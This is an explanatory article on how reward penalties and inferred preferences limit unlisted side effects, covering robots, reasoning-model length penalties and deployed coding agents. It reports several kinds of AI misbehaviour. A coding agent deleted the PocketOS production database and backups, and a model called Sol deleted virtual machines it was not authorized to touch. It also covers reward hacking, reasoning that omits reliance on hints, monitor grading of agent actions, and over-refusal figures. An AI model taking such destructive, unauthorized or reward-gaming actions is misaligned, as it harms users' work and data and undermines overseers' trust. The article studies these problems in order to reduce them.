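| Gait | Target speed (m/s) | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
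|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.375 | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Trot | 0.9 | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| Bounce | 1.5 | 90.7 | 93.9 |

If these figures are in joules, the reward for walking was about 16 times the energy penalty, and the reward for bouncing was about 5.5 times the penalty, so the penalty's weight was well below the level at which standing still would have scored higher.

Without the energy penalty, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out the motors of a real one. With the penalty, the robot also improved on five quantities that designers often penalize separately: torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of its commands. In this case one general penalty replaced five specific ones, which is encouraging for designers who want to keep the list short.

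The energy penalty does not cover hard footfalls, which can quickly damage the robot on rough ground, so Fu and colleagues suggest penalizing them separately. The training terrain also mattered. Even with the energy penalty, all ten runs on perfectly flat ground produced unnatural, unstable gaits. The formula also measures only part of the energy used. When a real motor holds a loaded joint in place, it draws current and heats up, but the formula adds no penalty because the joint speed is zero.

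### How a charge can create a reason to do damage

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by travelling 10 metres across a flowerbed or 14 metres around it. The task reward is the same either way, and the list of penalties doesn't include trampling flowers. Without a penalty for distance, the robot has no reason to prefer either route. The designer then adds a penalty of 0.1 per metre to save the battery. The robot now loses 1.0 by crossing and 1.4 by going around, so it scores 0.4 higher if it tramples the flowers.

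The new penalty measures energy correctly and reduces its use, but it makes an unlisted harm worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the robot can now improve the attribute the designer added by sacrificing one that is still missing from the list. The same thing happened in the corridor example at the start, where the robot lost a point for every step. Without that penalty, all three routes would have earned 10 points, and the robot would have gained nothing by breaking the vase.

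A designer who notices the damage can add a penalty of 0.5 for trampling, which is enough to make the robot go round the flowers. If somebody later doubles the distance charge to 0.2, the short cut saves 0.8 and the robot tramples the flowers again. Changing the weight of one penalty can therefore undo the protection another one gave.

If the flowerbed lay on the longer route instead, the distance charge would protect it. A resource charge can help or harm something unlisted, depending on whether damaging it saves effort.

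### Length penalties for language models

Language models trained to reason write long chains of thought before they answer, and every token takes computing time. Under the simplest length penalty, as described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 minus a small amount for each token, and a wrong answer scores 0.

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 90% of the time with 6,000. A correct answer earns 1 minus a penalty for length, and a wrong answer earns 0. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the expected reward is 0.784 for the short reasoning and 0.846 for the long. With a penalty of 0.03 per 1,000, it is 0.752 for the short and 0.738 for the long, so training favours the short reasoning even though it is less accurate.

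Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* uses a more careful version. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the penalty applies only if a large enough share of them succeed. Each successful attempt then receives

R − X · [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ), 0, 1)]^k

R is the original reward and ℓ is the attempt's length in tokens. The reference length, ℓ*, is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the successful attempts at the same prompt. An attempt can exceed ℓ* by a fraction δ without penalty. Beyond that, the deduction grows at a rate that depends on the exponent k, up to a maximum of X when the excess reaches s. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

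In an invented example with X = 0.5, δ = 0.2, s = 1.2, k = 1 and a reference length of 100,000 tokens, a successful attempt of 120,000 tokens loses no reward, one of 170,000 loses 0.25, and one of 220,000 or more loses 0.5. Even the longest successful attempt earns more than a failed one. On hard prompts, where few attempts succeed, the model can reason at any length without a length penalty.

Xiaomi's developers found that the penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in token use, but they give no separate figures for its effect. The model's answers still tended to get longer as its scores rose. The developers had a clear reason to save tokens, since reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million and 44% of that went to generating the attempts.

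### What shorter reasoning does to accuracy

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares how several penalties affect the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports averages over six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Fixed, per reasoning step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
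| Adaptive | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty lowered accuracy most on hard problems. Accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, though it hardly changed on a set of difficult science questions. *Think Dense, Not Long* likewise attributes some of the harm from simple length penalties to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. The adaptive penalty cut token use by a third without lowering average accuracy, so much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary.

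*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy declined steadily as a plain length penalty shortened the reasoning. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers become shorter than the model can manage.

A length penalty can also close a loophole in the task reward. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so the model listed many emotion words to raise its chance of a match. The researchers tried three penalties for listing more words than the human labels contained. When the model listed eight words and the labels had four, the penalties multiplied the reward by 0.2, 0.5 or about 0.67. All three stopped the long lists, and the score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The researchers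 advise against the strictest penalty because it degraded the reward.

### Effects outside the training task

Accuracy on the trained task is something developers watch. Luc Feron and a co-author, in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, looked for changes they might miss. They trained small models on mathematics, mainly Qwen3-4B, with a reward of

accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

where z is how far an answer's length lies above or below the average for correct answers to the same problem, in standard deviations. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α is the penalty weight. Accuracy on a mathematics competition held steady.

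On other tasks, the penalized model took shortcuts. In one test, it had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained exactly one. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% after training with α = 0.4. This difference is only suggestive, as it rests on 100 attempts per model. In half of its wrong answers, the penalized model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When asked to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

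In another test, the model had to move one piece of a program and return the whole program. A more heavily penalized version of the model made the change but often left out the unchanged code after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model did the task as well as before. Its written reasoning showed no sign that it had decided to leave anything out.

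That matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out why it acts as it does. Feron and the co-author tested whether a length penalty makes models omit the revealing parts. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. This happened more often in models trained with a stronger length penalty. Shorter answers explained less than half of the increase at the strongest penalty, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest.

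An earlier paper reported the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, including cases where the model mentioned the professor and then claimed to reason independently. The newer measure is better suited to the question. However, the models were small, and even the most compressed wrote about 15% as much as before, so the result may not hold for larger models or stronger penalties. The length penalty made the models less thorough but more open about the hint, and a developer could not have predicted either effect from the penalty's formula.

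### Resource use as a stand-in for impact

The idea of limiting how much an agent changes the world comes from work on mild optimisation, which seeks AIs that do a job well enough without going to extremes. The robot researchers and Xiaomi had other aims. The entry *soft optimizer* describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting one car makes success very likely but never certain, so the AI can always gain a little by painting more. If using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, always improves the outcome, the AI will use all the energy in the universe. Telling it to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 doesn't solve this, because the extreme plans also qualify.

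An energy penalty can limit how many times an AI repeats a task. Suppose each attempt to paint a car pink has an independent 90% chance of success and carries an energy penalty of 0.001. The first attempt adds 0.9 to the chance of a pink car, the second 0.09, the third 0.009 and the fourth 0.0009. The fourth adds less than the penalty, so the AI stops after three.

An energy charge limits energy use on any task with a bounded reward. If the task reward never exceeds 1 and doing nothing earns 0, the best policy's expected energy charge cannot exceed 1, because otherwise doing nothing would be better. At 0.001 per joule, the policy uses at most 1,000 joules on average, and the chance that it uses a million or more is at most one in 1,000. Any harm that takes a million joules is therefore at most that likely. Like the quantilizer's bound, this limit holds even if nobody has identified the harm.

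Another advantage of penalizing energy use is that it varies from one action to another, unlike some other general measures. Every action has some tiny effect on everything that happens later, so, as Arbital's *Low impact* points out, a penalty for the number of things affected would be the same for every action.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post on attainable utility preservation, gives a further reason to connect resources with impact. Making one paperclip has little impact because the maker can still do many other things with the remaining energy, whereas turning the planet into paperclips uses up the resources every other goal would need.

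### Harm that takes little energy

An energy penalty can deter only harms that need more energy than the job itself. Suppose cleaning a hospital floor takes a robot 100,000 joules and earns it 1 point. The penalty must be below 0.00001 points per joule, or the robot will not clean. Unplugging a freezer full of vaccines takes about 10 joules, so the robot loses less than 0.0001 points for doing it, which is too little to deter it. If the freezer's cable is in the way and going round it would take 50 joules, the penalty gives the robot a reason to pull the plug.

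Harm depends on what the energy does, much as the danger of the chemical waste that Lindner and colleagues describe depends on its toxicity rather than its mass. Forging a signature or raising a false alarm takes almost no energy, while heating a school takes a lot. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want the AI to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, but an energy penalty favours whichever shutdown takes the least energy.

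The designer also has to decide whose energy counts. The forum post *Laziness in AI* points out that an agent that limits its effort protects its own energy reserves more than it protects other agents. If only its own use counts, it can still do damage with little energy by releasing the brake on a parked lorry, or it can build a second machine whose energy use isn't counted. If all energy use counts, it gains by stopping people from using energy, and a powerful enough agent would gain by putting out the stars. The designer could penalize only increases over the energy that would have been used if the agent had done nothing, but that brings back the difficulties of the inaction baseline.

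Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) considers penalising computation instead. Searching for a better plan uses computation, so the agent has to weigh the likely benefit of searching further against the penalty. It might therefore stop before it finds an extreme plan. The penalty could also protect other safety measures. The mild optimisation entry edited by plex (2020) warns that an AI striving to reduce its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place would tend to break any impact measure with a subtle flaw. An agent penalised for computation might stop searching before it found the flaw.

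According to the same entry, a limit on effort does not clearly rule out an AI replacing itself with a simple maximiser, since this may take little work and gets the task done. A penalty on computation also discourages the thinking that prevents accidents. Checking whether a cable powers a freezer uses computation, and if the reward ignores the vaccines, the agent gains nothing by checking. The short cuts in the spelling test are a small example of this problem.

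## Inferring the missing penalties from the world and from feedback

Researchers have also looked for ways to let an agent discover harms that its designer didn't list, such as the spoiled vaccines. Some of the evidence already exists, for example in how people have left a room or in the conditions the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The rest comes from people's reactions after the agent has done some damage.

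### What an intact vase reveals

An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that the people who use the room avoid breaking it. Shah and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm that infers the environment reward, the part of people's wishes that designers tend to forget. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase on the way. The robot has never watched Alice move about, so it looks only at the state of the room when it starts work and estimates which preferences would make that state likely.

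Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts out 10% sure that Alice minds broken vases. If she doesn't mind, she takes the shortest path and breaks the vase on 10% of her trips. If she does, she breaks it on 1%. After n trips, an intact vase has a probability of 0.9ⁿ under the first hypothesis and 0.99ⁿ under the second, so by Bayes' rule

P(minds | intact) = 0.1 · 0.99ⁿ / (0.1 · 0.99ⁿ + 0.9 · 0.9ⁿ)

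| Trips past the vase | Vase survives if Alice doesn't mind | Vase survives if she does | Probability that she minds | Expected cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 22% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 43% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 93% | 4.6 |

The last column assumes that a broken vase is worth −5 points to Alice if she minds. In the corridor example, the route past the vase earned 2 points more than the clean one. The robot should therefore take the clean route once Alice has made about 20 trips, even though nobody has told it about vases.

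If Alice never walks near the vase, it survives under both hypotheses and the probability stays at 10%. Walking on an ordinary carpet leaves no trace, so we can infer little from its state about whether she minds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, a carpet so pristine that people must have kept off it on purpose.

The full algorithm considers many possible preferences at once. It treats Alice's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weights θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely:

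p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of actions by Alice that would have ended in s₀. The model assumes she acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always picks the best action when a lot is. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the task reward.

Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in small gridworlds.

| World | Task reward alone | Penalty for any changed feature | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
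|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train running on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, which the task reward omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

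In the second world, the agent with a penalty for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the fourth world, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The inferring robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and it kept the train supplied. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. That inference fitted the evidence equally well and happened to do no harm.

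The robot broke the distant vase because Alice's route gave her no chance to break it. When the researchers withheld her starting point, the robot also considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and left the vase alone. Withholding the starting point helps only with harms Alice could have caused. If nobody could reach a vase on a high shelf, a flying robot can't infer from the intact vase that people want it unbroken, and a more capable agent can do more things that no person ever had the chance to avoid. Shah and colleagues also note that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do.

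The method also needs a world that people have already arranged to their liking. Given a littered street, it would tend to infer that people don't mind litter. It also needs a rough estimate of how long people have been acting in that world. When the robot overestimated the duration, it still learned what to leave alone, but it undervalued tasks, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that a person doesn't want apples very much.

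The gridworld version relied on hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with learned features and a learned model that works backwards through human actions. In simulated robots, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it. These robots are a much more complex setting than gridworlds, but the experiment tested whether the algorithm could copy a skill, not whether it would avoid side effects such as breaking a vase.

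### Reading the reward in its original setting

The reward a designer writes is evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. She gives dirt a higher reward than grass and doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava. If it instead treats the reward as evidence of what she wanted on grass and dirt, it has no reason to trust the value the reward assigns to lava.

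The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training setting:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k · V)

V is the true reward the robot earns in training by following the written reward, and k is larger for a more skilful designer. V depends on the true value of grass, so the written reward gives the robot information about that value. The training map has no lava, so V doesn't depend on lava's true value, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it read the reward.

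That uncertainty protects people only if the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching its destination and loses 1 per step, and a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across one lava square, 4 steps | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Around the lava, 7 steps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

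A robot that maximises the average of the plausible rewards crosses the lava, as it would with the literal reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case instead, so it goes around the lava. They sampled a set of plausible rewards and, at each step, applied whichever was worst for that step. This was more robust than choosing a single worst reward for the whole journey, probably because no one sample had to be pessimistic about every type of terrain.

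Planning for the worst case again requires choosing a baseline. Adding a constant to every feature doesn't change which route has the best average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case, so the robot has to measure rewards relative to something. If it measures them relative to the starting state, it stays put when it is very uncertain. Measuring them relative to its typical behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

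The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, each square was described by 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of safe terrain. The robot had no lava indicator in this version, but it still entered lava in far fewer runs than a robot that followed the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as the target.

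A robot that avoids unfamiliar squares avoids a pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would have to ask the designer questions. The method also cannot detect damage that occurred in training and that the designer missed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the written reward leads to nearly ideal behaviour in training. If the robot broke vases throughout training and the designer never looked, the method treats those breakages as behaviour she was happy with.

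### Learning a penalty from people's reactions

People can also tell the agent about damage after it happens. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study harms that are unwelcome but not catastrophic, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box over it. Their agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again.

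The user sets a slack, which is the amount of task reward the agent may give up, and the agent does as little damage as it can within that allowance. The method doesn't subtract the learned penalty from the task reward, so nobody has to convert dirt on a rug into seconds of delay. The smallest slack that avoids all known harm is the difference in task reward between the best plan and the best harmless plan. In the corridor example, this is 6 − 4 = 2 points. In the experiments, it was usually at most 15% of the cost of the task.

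| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact figures |
| Strict approval | A yes or no, with no for any harm | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | A yes or no, with no only for severe harm | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | A person stops the agent and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
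| Demonstrations | Complete examples of the task done well | Places outside the examples stay unknown |
| Exploration | Penalties for actions the agent tries in a simulator | Somebody must already have put the penalties in |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these forms of feedback on 15 × 15 grids, with a penalty of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. The tasks were pushing the box and driving past puddles without splashing pedestrians. Corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 queries. Demonstrations did not always reduce it, even when the agent received more of them. When some harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse because the agent couldn't tell which option was less harmful.

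The best feedback format varies from place to place, and *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the agent switch between formats. In each part of a room with vases, the agent picks the format from which it expects to learn most, and it asks the questions that take people the most effort in only a few places.

### Subtracting features that a model has exploited

In language models, the fault is often that the reward overvalues some feature. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for such features after training from human feedback, without access to the original reward model. Since this training makes highly rewarded answers more common, a new network can learn an approximate reward by picking out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the model before training.

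A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at a time, then splits this reward into a sum. The researchers collect answers that people have labelled as exploiting the reward. They flag a feature if it raises the score on those answers and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Finally, they train the model again on

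R_clean − η · R_hack

where R_hack is the part of the reward that comes from flagged features, R_clean comes from the others, and η is a penalty weight.

For a reward that favoured long answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. The table compares the results with those of other penalties. The first column shows the gap between the proxy reward and a stand-in for the true reward. The other two columns come from a separate test on a model that had become too cautious.

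| Training | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Flagged features ignored | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features subtracted | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

With the penalty, the model refused far fewer harmless requests and slightly more harmful ones. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, and Beigi and colleagues accept that this limits its use against behaviours nobody has anticipated. It also finds only features that raise the reward. If a reward model gives medical advice the same score whether or not it asks about allergies, leaving out the question doesn't raise the reward, so the method has no feature to subtract.

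### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does not try to identify the harm at all. The agent trusts a reward less when its own estimates conflict or when people disagree. With the settings used in the experiments, each action's score is

J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

Here μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the human ratings. An action with an average estimated value of 8 and a total uncertainty of 3 scores 2, while an action with a value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 3.3, so the agent prefers the second action.

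The formula works as intended only when μ is positive. An action with an estimated value of −10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores −2, so it ranks above a guaranteed loss of 3, even though a cautious agent should avoid an uncertain disaster. Subtracting the uncertainty from μ would avoid this problem.

In a 10 × 10 gridworld with three traps that gave reward, the agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 runs, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits of a standard learner. Its average reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard learner. Most of that difference is reward from the traps, which the agent was right to avoid. But walking directly to the goal would have earned about 8, so the agent seems to have reached the goal only rarely.

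In a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting the reward reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting the reward based on the agent's own uncertainty alone reduced them to 4, using human disagreement alone reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to about zero.

The human ratings were simulated, and Singha made one of the three raters much more erratic at the traps than elsewhere. The experiment therefore assumed that people disagree most where the reward is wrong. That assumption often fails for unlisted harms. If three people rate the delivery robot's route and none of them notices the vase, they will agree on the score, and the agent will have no reason to give it less weight.

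### Harms the agent cannot represent

An agent can learn to avoid a harm only if its description of the world differs between harmful and harmless cases. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by letting the box-pushing agent learn only from whether it was pushing the box, without the type of floor. People's feedback then seemed inconsistent, because the same action was harmful on some squares and harmless on others, and the agent no longer learned to avoid the damage properly. For example, if a fifth of the squares had a rug and pushing the box over each one carried a penalty of 10, the agent would learn an average penalty of 2 for pushing the box anywhere, which gives it no reason to steer around the rug.

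Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would approximate the true reward well. Liu and colleagues note that such sums remain common because they keep the inference manageable.

Adding more features can instead make the robot too cautious. If it records the pattern of every carpet, a new pattern is as unfamiliar to it as lava, and planning for the worst case would keep it out of most rooms. Someone then has to tell it which differences matter, which is part of the work the method was supposed to save.

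### Changing the room instead of the robot

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried changing the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. The agent shows a person a few sample runs. The person estimates the damage and picks the change with the largest reduction in damage minus the cost of the change. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it blocks the task or fails to reduce the damage.

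The box-pushing world had 24 possible changes, such as moving a vase for 1 point or covering a rug for 0.2 points per square. Damaging the rug or the vase carried a penalty of 5. After at most five sample runs, the person (simulated by a program) found a change that prevented avoidable damage without altering the agent's route. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well and halved the number of trials. In a driving world with potholes, trying every option prevented the damage after ten sample runs, while trying at most four only reduced it.

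This works even for an agent that cannot tell a rug from a bare floor, and it can prevent damage that the agent could not avoid by any route. It suits a home or a warehouse, where one agent repeats the same job and its owner can move things around. With several agents or changing tasks, a change that helps one job may get in the way of another. The person also has to know about the damage, because the algorithm starts from the person's existing model of the harm. If the box were slowly wearing through a cable under the rug without anyone knowing, nobody would think to move the cable.

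## Destructive actions by deployed coding agents

In the box-pushing world, the researchers could reset the grid after the agent dirtied a rug. Coding agents are language models that write programs and run commands on real computers, where people keep files and databases they depend on. Some agents have deleted data that nobody asked them to touch. Their developers have started training them to be more careful, but caution about one kind of damage has not reliably carried over to others.

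### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs rental businesses, mostly car hire firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its entire production database (the live data its customers work with) and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosts the data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is a separate business from Anthropic, although *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates it.

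The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry says the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. By its own account, the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. The company's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, did not know that the token also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the request that deleted the volume also erased its backups.

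Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of PocketOS's customers cannot operate without its software. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the newest backup the company could restore was three months old, so rental firms lost access to three months of reservations. The outage lasted about 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

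### Which cost was unlisted

Anthropic does not publish its training rewards, so the incident cannot show whether the reward left out a penalty for losing data. The agent's written instructions are easier to examine, because the agent listed the rules it had broken when Crane asked for an explanation. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes one that forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The rule's examples were a forced push and a hard reset, which can both erase work.

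Read literally, the rule applied only to git commands, so it did not cover the most damaging thing the agent could do, which was to delete a volume through a hosting company. The agent later called this "far worse than a force push". This looks like the nearest unblocked strategy, except that nothing suggests the agent was searching for a way around the rule. Its confession is also weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

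Railway had already foreseen this harm for human customers. According to a reply in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, volumes deleted through Railway's website already had a grace period. Requests sent by programs took a different route, which deleted the volume immediately. The request printed in Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contains little more than an access token and the volume's identifier. After the incident, Railway gave deletions requested by programs the same 48-hour delay.

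A penalty for irreversible changes would apply to a deletion by any route. But the agent would have had to know that the deletion could be undone if made through the website but not if made through a program. The 48-hour delay protects the data regardless of what the agent knows, much as covering the rug protected it in Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiment. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion.

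### What user reports can and cannot show

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, gives figures for 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents. The project collects public posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model sorts them into fourteen categories. The published figures exclude posts from X and labels the model assigned with confidence below 0.9. A report can have several labels. The most common, overeagerness, applies to 1,566 reports (43.4%), and a catch-all label for other misalignment applies to almost as many. The model labeled 622 reports (17.2%) as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking.

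The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports. It rated the harm as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121 reports (3.4%).

These figures do not show how often agents misbehave, because that would require knowing how many tasks went well, and people rarely post about those. Each type of incident's share of the reports can also differ greatly from its share of actual incidents. Suppose agents delete files in 1,000 tasks and make unrequested edits in 100,000, and users report half of the deletions but only one in 200 of the edits. The collection would then hold 500 reports of each, although deletions made up only about 1% of the incidents.

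Labelling by a language model adds more errors. The classifier's only input is what the user wrote, and an angry user may not mention having given the agent permission. Requiring high confidence removes doubtful cases, but not those the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The project describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

The reports also cannot show that training caused the behaviour, even when the label is "reward hacking". Researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their training. Notebookcheck describes a Reddit user's account of an AI assistant that wrote a script to remove temporary Python folders. The script used a backslash where Windows PowerShell needed a different character. Windows interpreted the backslash as the top level of the drive and deleted everything on it. A classifier could fairly label this a destructive action, but it may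 have been a simple punctuation error that no penalty for deleting data would have prevented.

The collection is more useful for finding kinds of harm that developers have not yet penalized, because a single credible report is enough to identify one.

### Rewarding Codex for keeping a user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on one version of its coding agent Codex, describes training the agent to avoid destructive actions when it finds edits that a user made while it was working. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions in that situation. For example, an agent that finds a file in an unexpected state may restore the version it remembers and erase the user's work.

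OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning that made conflicting edits during the agent's runs, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them. If every run contains such edits, this bonus works like an equally large penalty for reverting them.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the next version, which had the same kind of training, scored 0.76.

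The effect of the training is hard to isolate. OpenAI describes the simulated user as part of the Max model's training, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained 0.04 over its predecessor, almost as much as the 0.05 that Max added. The models differ in other ways, and the cards include no comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the simulated user.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI kept the training for that model and also instructed the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to avoid overwriting work even without such an instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on a test that plants a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace.

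| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not overwrite the user's work | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Does not overwrite it and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the user's work alone, but equally good at finishing the task while leaving that work alone. OpenAI concluded that Sol remained strong at avoiding overwrites.

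### Damage of other kinds

OpenAI also looked for a wider range of misbehaviour. It took the opening parts of coding sessions by its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them, while another model simulated the responses of files and tools. A monitor graded each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

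Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), citing the June preview card, reports destructive behaviour rates of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. That is about a sixfold increase, whereas the failure rate on the overwriting test rose only from 12% to 17%. Two models are too few to establish how well the test predicts other damage, but in this case its results gave little indication of the larger increase.

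In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the processes running on them and deleted working files, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. This case differs from the Codex training, in which a simulated user edited files while the agent worked. Here nobody was editing files, and Sol's mistake was to pick the wrong machines.

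OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to Sol's habit of "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". An incomplete reward similarly leaves unlisted harms unpenalised. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and it advises users to supervise the model during long tasks. It also stresses that the absolute rates are low.

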